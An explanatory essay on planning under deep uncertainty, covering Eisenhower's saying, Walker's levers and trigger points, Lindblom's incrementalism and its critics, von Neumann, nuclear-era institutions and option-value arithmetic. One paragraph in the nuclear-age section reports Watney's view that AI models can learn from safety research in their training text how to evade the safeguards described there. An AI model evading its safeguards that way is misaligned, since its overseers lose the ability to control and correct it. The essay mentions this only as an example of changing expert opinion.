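# Planning under deep uncertainty: policy levers kept ready and indicators that show when to use them

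## What does the saying mean, and what kind of uncertainty is it about?

Planning under deep uncertainty is a way of making policy when nobody can predict what will happen and the people involved cannot agree on the odds. Because a fixed plan is then likely to be wrong in some important way, planners prepare several possible actions in advance and keep them ready to use. They watch for signs of which future is unfolding and act when events reach a threshold they set beforehand. Much of the theory comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Versions of the practice are used in flood defence, river management, central banking, pandemic preparation, the oil business and AI governance.

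The best-known statement of the attitude behind planning under deep uncertainty comes from Dwight Eisenhower, the American general who became president in 1953: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything."

### Eisenhower's saying

Eisenhower credited the idea to someone else. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* lists a 1950 letter in which he told an American diplomat of a remark by "a very successful soldier": "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." Others had expressed similar ideas earlier. A war correspondent for the British *Daily News* wrote in 1877 that plans lose their value once the fighting begins, and Winston Churchill wrote in his memoir *A Roving Commission* that the best generals "arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans".

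Eisenhower gave the famous version on 14 November 1957, as the Eisenhower Library confirms in its collection of his quotations. He was speaking to a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a roster of people the government could call on in an emergency. He had set up the reserve the year before by *Executive Order 10660* (1956). The audience were business leaders, according to the military journal Joint Force Quarterly.

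He told them a story about the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, Kansas. Before the United States entered the First World War, its officers worked their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne, in France. A group of young reformers thought this was silly. They wanted maps of places where the American Army might really fight, and the college switched to maps of the country around Leavenworth and of Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. *The Next Hurricane Harvey* (2018), a post about disaster preparation on the blog Necessary Facts, reprints the story at length.

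The story is good evidence that sensible people misjudge where the next war will be. It is weaker evidence for the value of planning, because Eisenhower offered no comparison. Officers who had kept practising with the French maps might have done even better. The writer in Joint Force Quarterly, a former military planner, suggests that planning helped because the skills the officers gained from it mattered more than the plans and were as useful in Champagne as in Pennsylvania. This interpretation is plausible, but neither he nor Eisenhower tested it.

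Eisenhower then argued that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned for. The first thing to do when it arrives, he said, is to take all the plans off the top shelf and throw them out of the window. But people who have not been planning cannot start work, "intelligently at least". He closed by saying that the reason to plan is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem" that one may someday have to solve, as quoted in Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*.

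A third version appeared in 1962, when Richard Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, quoted him in the book *Six Crises* as saying that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". The quotation sites WIST (2010) and Today in Science History both trace the "useless" wording to Nixon's book. The small differences between the versions matter for the argument. The soldier in the 1950 version said only that peacetime plans, which officers draw up before they know whom they will fight or where, were of "no particular value". The 1957 version dropped the restriction to peacetime and changed "no particular value" to "worthless".

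The argument also depends heavily on its definition of an emergency. The timing and details of many emergencies surprise people, but the kind of emergency hardly does. A fire brigade does not know which building will burn next week, but it knows that one will, and it can write instructions that fit most fires well. A plan loses its worth only to the extent that it depends on details that turn out differently.

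Some results of planning can still be useful when the details turn out differently. Eisenhower named knowledge of the problem, such as which roads flood, which suppliers have no substitute and which decisions take longest. Officials who have planned together also have working relationships, and know whom to call in an emergency and whose answers to trust. A legislature that has debated an emergency in calm times may have granted legal powers that an agency can use in a different one. Stocks of fuel, medicine or money usually have uses beyond their original purpose. Staff who have rehearsed a routine, such as emptying a building or setting up a command post, can carry it out in emergencies the exercise didn't cover. All of this needs upkeep, because knowledge and relationships leave with the people who hold them, and stocks expire.

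The saying is overstated, because organisations do sometimes use plans more or less as written. A former military and city planner who reposted Quote Investigator's history of the saying objected that armed forces keep contingency plans for nearly everything, test them in exercises with allies and take them out as a crisis approaches. In his account, such plans formed the basis of the American campaigns in both major wars against Iraq, which went well, while the occupation that followed went badly for lack of good plans or good execution. This is one practitioner's testimony, but it fits the advice of Paul Davis, who reviewed two decades of work at RAND in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). Davis recommended fairly detailed plans for the alternative courses of events that planners can foresee, and hedges such as reserves and research for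 shocks that nobody can practically plan for in detail.

Without the exaggeration, the saying means that preparation keeps much of its value when events don't go as planned. This claim can be tested against experience. How well it holds in emergencies that nobody foresaw may differ between an army, a central bank and a flood authority.

### Deep uncertainty and calculable risk

People can know the odds of an event without knowing whether it will happen. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for unknowns whose odds people can calculate, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

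New York's fire alarms are a clear case of risk in Knight's sense. Walker's farewell lecture at Delft, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), describes a RAND project he worked on in the early 1970s. The team used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict, for every street alarm box in the Bronx, what share of its alarms would be for building fires. They predicted under half a percent for Box 2277 and almost 32 percent for Box 2209, about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the two boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but Box 2277 had no building fires and Box 2209 had 25, of which 12 were serious.

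Under the old rule, the fire department sent the nearest three engine companies and two ladder companies to an alarm from either box. An alarm from Box 2277 could empty the neighbourhood of fire engines minutes before a real fire at Box 2209. The department changed the rule to send fewer units to boxes with a low chance of a serious fire. It could do this without knowing when or where the next fire would start, but the method relied on the pattern of alarms holding steady from year to year. Walker warned that it would have worked poorly if the pattern had been shifting.

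John Maynard Keynes had in mind matters where no such record helps. On these, he wrote in 1937, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", and yet people have to act and so do their best to overlook the fact. The term now in use for this condition received its standard definition from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book about long-term policy. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

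- the right models of how the parts of the system act on each other;
- the probability distributions for the main unknown quantities in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Climate change meets all three conditions. Scientists do not fully understand how natural processes lead to higher temperatures, and they understand even less about what the change will mean for a particular region. Some scientists hold that no one can put reliable odds on different emissions paths, while others reply that if experts decline to give odds, less informed people will supply their own. Governments disagree about how much protection is worth its cost.

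Under this definition, disagreement alone is enough to make uncertainty deep. If two groups of experts are each confident in a different model, an official who must choose between them still faces deep uncertainty. More research will not always resolve the disagreement, particularly when it is about what people ought to value.

In Davis's version of the distinction, the odds in poker are normal uncertainty, and so are probabilities that rest on judgement, provided that somebody has determined them soundly. The test is therefore whether the number has grounds that the other parties have reason to accept. This answers fairly well the possible objection that one can always write down a probability, if only as a statement of personal belief. A planner can say that a financial collapse has a 5 percent chance in the next decade, but a colleague who says 20 percent may have just as good a case,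 and the best policy may differ between the two.

Walker placed an intermediate level between calculable risk and a future that nobody can know. At this level, analysts can describe several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. They usually write scenarios and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, but they cannot tell whether the scenarios cover nearly all of the possible futures or only a small part. Walker's example of mistaking one level for another was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, who told a congressional committee in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the economy worked. Walker thought Greenspan had used the tools of probability on a future too uncertain for them. The example is not clear-cut, since Walker himself noted that some people had forecast the mortgage crisis. Most people did not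 expect bad mortgages to make banks fail and the bank failures to cause a global recession.

### Predict and act, monitor and adapt

Walker subtitled his lecture "From Predict And Act To Monitor And Adapt". To predict and act is to forecast the future, work out the best policy for that forecast and carry it out. This approach suits short-term problems in well-understood systems, and it succeeded in the Bronx fire project. But the policy is best only if the assumptions hold, so a colleague of Walker's called the approach "plan and pray".

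"Monitor and adapt" means starting with a policy that looks reasonable now, deciding in advance what would show that it is failing, and preparing the changes to make if it does. Walker compared this to a long sea voyage, in which the captain keeps the same destination but changes the route to avoid storms or icebergs. His worked example was an airport that may need to expand but is close to a built-up area.

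The planners first define success as a good match between airport capacity and demand. They choose a basic policy, in this case a new runway, and note that it depends on demand continuing to grow and on the noise not provoking strong protests. Then they ask how the policy could fail. Protest over noise is nearly certain, so they offer residents compensation at once. Demand is far harder to foresee. If it grew much faster than expected, delays would mount and airlines might move elsewhere. The planners therefore track demand, set a level at which they will respond, and plan in advance how to shift cargo or low-cost flights to neighbouring airports. Preparing that shift costs little, and the airport may never need it. This advance preparation is also meant to distinguish the method from muddling through, the ordinary practice of making policy by small steps and corrections.

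Walker, who was advocating a method he had helped invent, acknowledged that nobody had yet established that it worked. Citing earlier RAND research, he said that following a single plan over the years cannot prove that it works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. He also said that the method's costs and benefits compared with ordinary policymaking still needed study, and that existing laws often did not support a policy that changes automatically when an outside event occurs.

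### Levers, indicators and trigger points in a household

The field's vocabulary is easier to learn from a small example. Suppose a couple lives mainly on one salary, from a firm that might close, and they cannot estimate how likely that is. They also disagree about whether moving to another city for work would be a disaster or a fresh start, so they differ over values as well as facts.

A *policy lever* is an action that an actor has the authority and the means to take. The couple can cut spending, draw on savings, take in a lodger or sell the house. Taking in a lodger is a lever only if their mortgage allows it. A bank loan may stop being a lever when the salary ends, since banks prefer to lend to people with jobs. To keep that option, the couple must arrange a credit line before they need it.

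A *portfolio* is a set of levers chosen together so that some of them will help in each of many futures. For example, savings cover a short gap between jobs, but they do little if the whole trade is disappearing, in which case the earner needs retraining. Savings would also help with an illness, which the couple had not planned for.

An *indicator*, which Walker and others call a signpost, is a quantity or event that people watch to help them tell which future is unfolding. Examples are a hiring freeze at the firm and, after a layoff, the couple's savings balance. A *trigger point* is the value of an indicator at which the couple has agreed to take a prepared action, or at least decide whether to take it. *Lead time* is the time between deciding to use a lever and the lever taking effect.

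Lead time limits how low the trigger point can be set. Suppose the couple has 18,000 in savings and, after a layoff, spends 2,000 a month more than their remaining income. The money lasts nine months. If a house takes five months to sell, they need 10,000 left when they decide to sell, so they must decide by the end of the fourth month. A trigger point of 12,000, which they would reach after three months, leaves one month to spare. If they wait until the balance has fallen to 6,000, when the danger is much plainer, the money will run out two months before the sale is complete.

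## Is this more than muddling through?

Without a trigger point, the couple would probably muddle through a layoff. They would cut some spending, see how the month went, and cut more or take in a lodger if money still ran short. Governments make a good deal of policy the same way. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this is a real method, and usually a better one than the textbooks recommend. If he was right, planners need a good reason to spend time and money preparing levers and agreeing on trigger points in advance.

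### Lindblom's case for small steps

Lindblom called the textbook approach the "root" method because an official starts from fundamentals each time. He first decides which goals to pursue and how much each matters. He then lists every policy that might serve them, traces the important consequences of each, and picks the best. This can work for narrow problems. Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, had observed that a simple model could capture most of what affects traffic on New York's George Washington Bridge, but only a trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

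Nobody can fully analyse a large problem. Lindblom's example, in the section *Non-Comprehensive Analysis*, was the soil bank, an American programme that paid farmers to take land out of production. Such a programme changes farm incomes, which may affect how many people move to the cities. That could loosen family ties, increase the need for social security and so raise taxes. The programme also changes crop prices abroad, which affects foreign relations. No official can trace all these effects, so officials leave most of them out. Lindblom objected that users of the root method do this by accident, believing they have left out nothing important.

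His alternative was the "branch" method, or "successive limited comparisons", which starts from the policy already in force. The official considers only a few policies that differ slightly from it, and studies only the points on which they differ. To choose between two procedures for juvenile courts, for example, he can look at what happened when courts changed their procedures before, without needing a theory of what causes delinquency. He then takes a step, sees what follows and makes a new comparison, and his goals may change along the way.

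Lindblom gave four reasons why muddling through in small steps avoids serious lasting mistakes. Officials have learned from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. They need not predict the effects of a big jump, because they never expect one decision to settle the problem. Each new step lets them test the predictions behind the previous one. And they can often fix an error sooner than if the steps were large and far apart. These reasons hold only if the next step resembles earlier ones and its results appear in time to guide the step after it. Critics later focused on cases where one of these conditions fails.

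Lindblom also argued that if an agency ignores a harmful consequence of its policy, somebody else will complain about it or prevent it. In a country where people are free to organise, he wrote, almost every interest has a "watchdog", such as a farm group, a trade union or another government agency. He admitted that some watchdogs are weak, and that an agency might do the damage before anyone could stop it.

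Under the root method, people who cannot agree on goals have no way to tell a good policy from a bad one. Lindblom's most original step, under the heading *The Test of 'Good' Policy*, was to propose that they ask whether they can agree on the policy itself. On one account, Congress kept agreeing to extend old-age insurance because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes and conservatives hoped to reduce union demands for private pensions. Labour mediators told Lindblom that the two sides in a dispute could accept a specific proposal without agreeing on the principles for settling it.

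This matters under deep uncertainty because disagreement over how to value outcomes is one of its three defining conditions. Two parties who will never agree on what flood protection is worth may still agree to raise a dike by half a metre. But their agreement shows only that they accept the step. Raising the dike may burden others, including people not yet born, and both parties may be making the same mistake about the facts.

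Lindblom acknowledged other defects. Officials who compare only policies similar to current ones may miss an excellent one because nothing in their past steps suggests it, and he expected policies to go on being "as foolish as they are wise". He still preferred the branch method to what he called a futile attempt at superhuman comprehensiveness, and he thought officials could use it more skilfully if they understood what they were doing.

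In *Incrementalism* (2015), Jonathan Bendor judged that the evidence for Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis had grown stronger since 1959, both on the limits of individual reasoning and on the effects of conflicting preferences. He found the case for Lindblom's remedy, taking small steps, more mixed. That verdict is reasonable, because the failure of comprehensive analysis does not show that small steps succeed.

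### The refinements of 1979

Twenty years later, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom distinguished incremental politics, in which policy changes by small steps, from incremental analysis, a way of thinking about policy. A legislature may take small steps without analysing anything, and an analyst may study small changes even during a revolution.

Lindblom also distinguished three kinds of analysis. Simple incremental analysis looks only at policies close to the present one. Disjointed incrementalism adds several other shortcuts, such as focusing more on ills to remedy than on ideals to reach, and dividing the work among many people with different interests. In strategic analysis, the broadest kind, the analyst accepts that studying everything is impossible and deliberately chooses shortcuts, such as planning a series of trials. Lindblom wanted strategic analysis to replace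 comprehensiveness as the ideal.

Planning with levers, indicators and trigger points fits this third description fairly well, since it also does without a full forecast. In that sense, the method is closer to Lindblom's later position than its advocates suggest when they contrast it with muddling through.

In the 1979 essay, Lindblom also conceded that bargaining among interests worked poorly on the biggest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and the power of corporations. He believed that business influence kept some alternatives on these questions from being seriously considered. He also saw a use for speculative and even utopian thinking, because it can show people possibilities they would not reach by comparing policies that differ only slightly.

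### Inertia, large turns and errors that nobody can undo

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, raised the best-known early objection in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small steps are suitable only when present policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the available means of dealing with it stay much the same. A health ministry facing a new virus may meet none of these conditions, since it has no record of similar steps to learn from. Dror also feared that officials who already disliked change would treat Lindblom's theory as permission to carry on as before.

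Lindblom replied that small steps need not mean slow change. They provoke less opposition than a grand reform, so a government may be able to take many of them quickly. Even a budget that grows by only 5 percent a year doubles in a little over fourteen years. This answers the claim that small steps cannot add up to much, but it doesn't help the health ministry, which lacks relevant experience. It also doesn't guarantee that officials who use the method will change anything. *Lindblom's lament*, a later article on incrementalism, attributes the gap between Lindblom's analysis and his disappointment to the "persistent pull of the status quo".

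In *Mixed-Scanning: A "Third" Approach to Decision-Making* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a different worry, that nothing in Lindblom's method gives a series of small steps a direction, so they may lead in a circle. He also thought that many small decisions only fill in the details of an earlier large one. After the United States entered the Korean War or committed to a space programme, for example, later budget votes depended on that first choice.

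Etzioni compared his solution to a weather satellite with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other examines the places where the first has shown something unusual. In policy, officials would first review the main alternatives roughly, reject those with a crippling objection, and then study the rest more closely. When carrying out their choice, they would take the cheap and reversible steps before the expensive and irreversible ones where possible, and review progress at set points. If conditions changed quickly, they would put more effort into the broad view.

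Lindblom later welcomed speculative thinking, which partly answers this objection. But officials may still fail to recognise a major turning point when they reach it. The United States entered the Vietnam War through a series of commitments, several of which looked modest at the time. A broad review might have shown where they were leading, but someone with enough standing would have had to say so, and the government would have had to be willing to listen.

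Small steps work least well when harm is sudden or late. Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised both problems in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979). A lake may absorb a little more pollution each year with no visible effect until the fish die, so the earlier results are misleading. Harm may also appear late. If an agency allows slightly more of a chemical every year, and the harm from each increase takes fifteen years to appear, the agency will have made fourteen more increases by the time doctors notice the effects of the first. The effects of those fourteen are still to come.

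Lindblom had partly anticipated this objection. In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), he and the philosopher David Braybrooke sorted decisions by how much they change and how well people understand them. For poorly understood decisions, they recommended disjointed incrementalism if the change was small, but offered no settled method if it was large, as in wars, revolutions and crises. This is an honest limit on the theory, but it gives officials little protection, because the agency in the example thinks it is making a small change and finds out otherwise when it is too late to correct it.

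### Competent muddling

Business readers took up Lindblom's ideas early. British economist John Kay recalled finding the 1959 article in a Penguin collection on business strategy, and noted that it was the only piece in the book still widely cited. In *Strategic Change: "Logical Incrementalism"* (1978), American management professor James Brian Quinn developed a version for companies.

Quinn interviewed executives at large firms, including General Motors, Xerox and the British glassmaker Pilkington. He found that major changes of strategy rarely came from formal planning. Executives began with a broad idea of where the company should go, tried parts of it, built support among colleagues and made firm commitments as late as they could. Decisions about acquisitions, reorganisation and relations with government ran on different timetables, so the executives could not settle everything in one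 plan. Quinn insisted that this was purposeful management, not muddling. His evidence does not support that much confidence, because executives looking back on a successful change may remember more purpose than they had, and he did not compare their firms with similar ones that followed a formal plan.

A group of writers on dangerous technology addressed the problem of catastrophic errors more directly. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), asked why the United States had suffered fewer disasters from new technologies than many people had feared. They found part of the answer in a set of practices for learning without taking the full risk. Woodhouse later developed the approach with David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, under the name "intelligent trial and error". Its main rules are:

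- Take strong precautions at the start, when nobody knows how large the danger is.
- Test for the worst risks deliberately, without waiting for an accident.
- Arrange for results to come back quickly, and for somebody to act on them.
- Keep correction cheap by avoiding large commitments that are hard to reverse.

Early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another, is a good example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments, and a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year worked out conditions for resuming them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that required tighter physical containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists also ran experiments to test the feared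 hazards. As the results proved reassuring, the institutes relaxed the rules.

The order of events mattered because, if the fears had been right, the precautions would have limited the damage while people learned. Since the fears proved largely mistaken, the main drawback was some delay and expense. The case was also unusually favourable because few laboratories could do the work at first, most depended on public money, and the scientists themselves had raised the alarm.

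Nuclear power in the United States went less well. In the 1960s electricity companies ordered reactors several times larger than any then in commercial operation there, before they had much experience with the smaller ones. A reactor takes years to build and lasts for decades, so design mistakes were slow to appear and expensive to fix. Collingridge had described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people cannot yet foresee why they should, but has become expensive to change by the time they know. He therefore favoured technologies that come in small units and take little time to build, even if a larger version was projected to cost less.

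Taken together, these writers suggest several differences between competent and aimless muddling. The following list is a synthesis of their advice and does not come from any one of them:

- People could survive the first step even if it turned out badly wrong.
- Before acting, officials write down what they expect and what result would make them change course.
- Somebody has the job of collecting the results, and gets them before the next step.
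- Officials postpone the commitments that are hardest to reverse and keep an alternative ready.
- Somebody regularly looks beyond the nearest options, in case a larger turn is needed.
- People whom a step may harm can object and get an answer.

Walker's airport plan does well on this list, but so would a plan from a careful agency unfamiliar with the idea of deep uncertainty. The advance preparation in his method is most useful when a lever has a long lead time, or when officials will find it hard to admit failure later. Where results come quickly and correction is easy, ordinary muddling through may do nearly as well for less money.

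### Von Neumann's "small, correct decisions"

John von Neumann made the case for small steps in a more dangerous setting four years before Lindblom's essay. He was a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His argument appeared in 1955 in "The Fabulous Future", a series about life in 1980 in the American magazine Fortune. The Free Press recounts that his contribution was different from the rest.

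Von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the world was running out of room to absorb technological change. Earlier technology had spread its effects over more territory, and countries had grown larger to manage them. This could not continue, because nuclear weapons, and perhaps soon control of the climate, could affect the whole earth. He then considered two master plans.

The first was to ban the dangerous technologies. Von Neumann thought this would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their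 conflicts. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint unless the disasters it was meant to prevent had already happened.

The second plan was to abolish war. He thought this was much better, but doubted that the will for it would last. Revulsion at war after the First World War had faded within about twenty years. The practical reasons to avoid war were stronger than ever, but people had believed that before and still fought.

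He wrote that what remained was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", taken day by day or year by year. He expected the world to need new political forms, but said nobody could work them out in advance and most first guesses about them are wrong. His own forecasts illustrate how first guesses can be wrong. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale by then.

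"Correct" is a demanding standard. Lindblom expected officials to make mistakes repeatedly and trusted them to notice and recover, but von Neumann was writing about nuclear weapons, where one mistake might leave nobody able to recover. If most first guesses are wrong, people can reach correct decisions only by testing their guesses and revising the wrong ones, and von Neumann did not explain how to do this safely with such weapons.

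His argument against bans was also too sweeping, because a ban on something narrow and easy to observe can be one of the small, correct decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The agreement covered specific products for which industry could find substitutes, and complying with it meant giving up much less than a whole field of science.

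### Competence and luck in the nuclear age

Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, revived von Neumann's phrase in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) and argued that history had proved von Neumann right. He pointed out that the following decades produced the International Atomic Energy Agency, treaties limiting nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. These are good evidence that new institutions appeared one at a time, but it is harder to establish how much they kept the world safe.

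The hotline is a clear case of learning from experience. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two governments took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer read out on the radio to save time. The following June, the governments agreed to set up a direct link. It was cheap, it dealt with a fault that both sides had just seen, and neither side needed to trust the other in order to use it.

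The 1963 test ban fits Lindblom's account of agreement even better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted different things and could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. But they did agree to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect violations without inspectors. Scientists had also been measuring fallout in milk and in children's teeth, so the public could see the harm accumulating. The agreement came eighteen years after Hiroshima, as Watney noted, and testing continued underground. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

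The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, offered most countries help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks in return for giving up nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons in the 1970s. Decades later the number was nine. The treaty probably helped by giving governments inspections and a common rule to point to. But it cannot be credited with the whole difference, because American alliances also gave several countries less reason to build a bomb, and Kennedy was describing a possibility.

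The near misses point more towards luck. On two occasions, in Watney's account, the outcome depended on the judgement of one Soviet officer. In October 1962 Vasily Arkhipov reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing, though the story rests largely on later recollections. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov reasoned well, since a real attack was unlikely to begin with only a few missiles. But nobody had designed the system to ensure that an officer with his judgement would be on duty that night.

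The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about how well governments managed the risk. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one. At 0.1 percent a year, that chance would have been about 92 percent. Eighty years without nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower annual risk, even though that risk is ten times smaller.

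Governments seem to have been competent at fixing faults they had survived, but they depended on luck to survive them. The hotline came after the Cuban crisis, and if the crisis had ended in war, nobody would have had the chance to learn from it. The rule of strong initial precaution is meant for such cases, but the nuclear powers largely ignored it. They built tens of thousands of weapons and put many on high alert while they were still learning how accidents and false alarms happen.

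Watney, writing about AI, expects far less time for such learning than the roughly quarter of a century it took to build the institutions of the nuclear age. He gave an example of how fast expert opinion can change. Two or three years earlier, by his account, AI safety researchers had favoured including safety research in the text used to train models, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now the opposite, because a model can learn from the same text how to evade the safeguards described there. A law that made the earlier advice compulsory would have locked in a mistake.

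Watney also rejected the idea that policymakers who make small decisions must be timid. He argued that policy often stands still for years and then changes all at once. Within about a year of the Soviet Union launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created the space agency NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a new programme of support for education. This pattern counts against Lindblom's claim that policy "does not move in leaps and bounds". Watney recommended preserving option value, the gain from being able to choose later, and having legislative text and working relationships ready before the next such moment. Otherwise, he warned, lawmakers will choose from whatever proposals happen to be available.

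## What is it worth to keep an option open?

Watney's advice to preserve option value rests on an idea that economists worked out in the 1970s. An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. For example, a family buys an option when it pays for foundations strong enough to carry a second storey. The stronger foundations cost more, and the family may never add the storey, so it needs a way to judge what the option is worth.

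The early papers were about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer could build on but nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In both cases, nobody knew how much people would later value the land. Planners usually replaced each unknown with its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and picked the plan with the best total. Henry showed that planners who do this choose irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk. They overlook that they will know more later and can use that knowledge only if they have kept the choice open.

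The argument for keeping an option open holds only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse, and the people deciding can learn more by waiting. The OECD lists these three conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis.

### The two-period formula

Arrow's co-author later set out the idea in its simplest form. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, imagined a tract of land and two periods, now and later. Society can develop the land now, in which case it stays developed, or preserve it and choose again later, when everyone will know what each use is worth. The option value of preserving it now is:

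V = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D is the later benefit of developed land, P is the later benefit of preserved land, and E denotes expected value. The first term is what society can expect if it learns D and P and then picks the larger. The second is what it can expect if it must pick in advance, knowing only the averages.

Suppose the project is a dam in a valley. Later, the dam will be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal probability, and the untouched valley will be worth 10. On average the dam is worth 15, so a planner who must choose in advance picks the dam and expects 15. A planner who can wait will build if the dam turns out to be worth 30 and otherwise keep the valley, for an average of 20. The difference of 5 is the option value. Building now makes sense only if the dam brings in at least 5 more than the valley in the first period. A planner who compared only the averages would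 build for any first-period gain.

V is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and do what looked best beforehand. But it is zero if the facts cannot change the decision. For example, if the dam would be worth either 30 or 12, the planner would build it in both cases and gain nothing by waiting for the news.

### Investing now or later

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for businesses in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a chance to invest to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option and should count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

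Their basic case, which Fisher also used, is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. It costs 880 to build, and the firm can never get the money back. A widget sells for 110 this year. Next year the price will change to either 165 or 55, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of 110 a year starting next year has a present value of 1,100, because 1,100 would earn 110 a year in interest.

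If the firm builds today, it can expect 110 now and 1,100 from later years. After paying 880 it is 330 ahead, so building looks worthwhile on an ordinary calculation. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price has gone up. The factory will then be worth 1,815, which is 935 more than it cost. If the price has gone down, the factory would be worth only 605, so the firm will not build. Half of 935 is 467.5, which has a present value of 425. Waiting is therefore worth 95 more than building today.

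This option value differs from the one in the land papers, although Fisher argued that the two are formally equivalent. Traeger (2013) showed the difference in *What's the Option?*, building on a correction that two other economists had published in 2005. In the factory example, if the firm waited a year but learned nothing, it would still build, and its gain of 330 would come a year late and be worth 300 today. Learning raises the value of waiting from 300 to 425, and this increase of 125 is the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described. Dixit and Pindyck measured the advantage of waiting over building at once, which is 95 because it also counts the 30 lost to the delay.

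A firm that compared its profit of 330 with the learning value of 125 would build today and lose 95. By Traeger's rule, it should compare 330 with the full expected value of waiting, 425. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated that a firm should invest once the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. In this example, delay costs 30 and the information is worth 125, so the firm waits.

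All these calculations use probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty do not have or cannot agree on. They can still consider the value of keeping an option open, but they need another way to compare their choices.

### Three sea walls

Suppose a town must build a sea wall, and the sea may rise slowly or fast. Engineers offer three designs, with all costs in present values:

- A high wall costs 100 and is enough in either case.
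- A low wall costs 60. If the sea rises fast, the town must rebuild it for another 90.
- A low wall on a wide base costs 70. If the sea rises fast, the town can raise it for another 45.

The wide base is an option because the town pays 10 extra now so that it can raise the wall later at half the cost of rebuilding. This assumes, for now, that the town will learn how fast the sea is rising in time to do the work.

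If the probability of a fast rise is *p*, the expected cost is 100 for the high wall, 60 + 90*p* for the low wall and 70 + 45*p* for the wide base. The wide base is the cheapest of the three when *p* is between about 0.22 and 0.67. The low wall is cheapest below that range, and the high wall is cheapest above it. When *p* is 0.5, the wide base has an expected cost of 92.5, which is 7.5 less than the high wall, the next cheapest option.

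Because this range is wide, an official who puts the chance of a fast rise at 30 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent can both support the wide base without settling their disagreement. But if a third official is convinced the chance is 80 percent, she has no reason, based on this calculation, to support it.

The town can also compare the walls by regret, which is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best choice for that future. The low wall is best if the sea rises slowly, with a cost of 60, and the high wall is best if it rises fast, with a cost of 100.

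| Design | Cost, slow rise | Cost, fast rise | Regret, slow rise | Regret, fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Low wall | 60 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Low wall on a wide base | 70 | 115 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the wide base, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 40 and 50 for the other choices. The town can apply this rule without estimating the probability of a fast rise. The wide base is close to the best choice in both futures, though it is never the best in hindsight.

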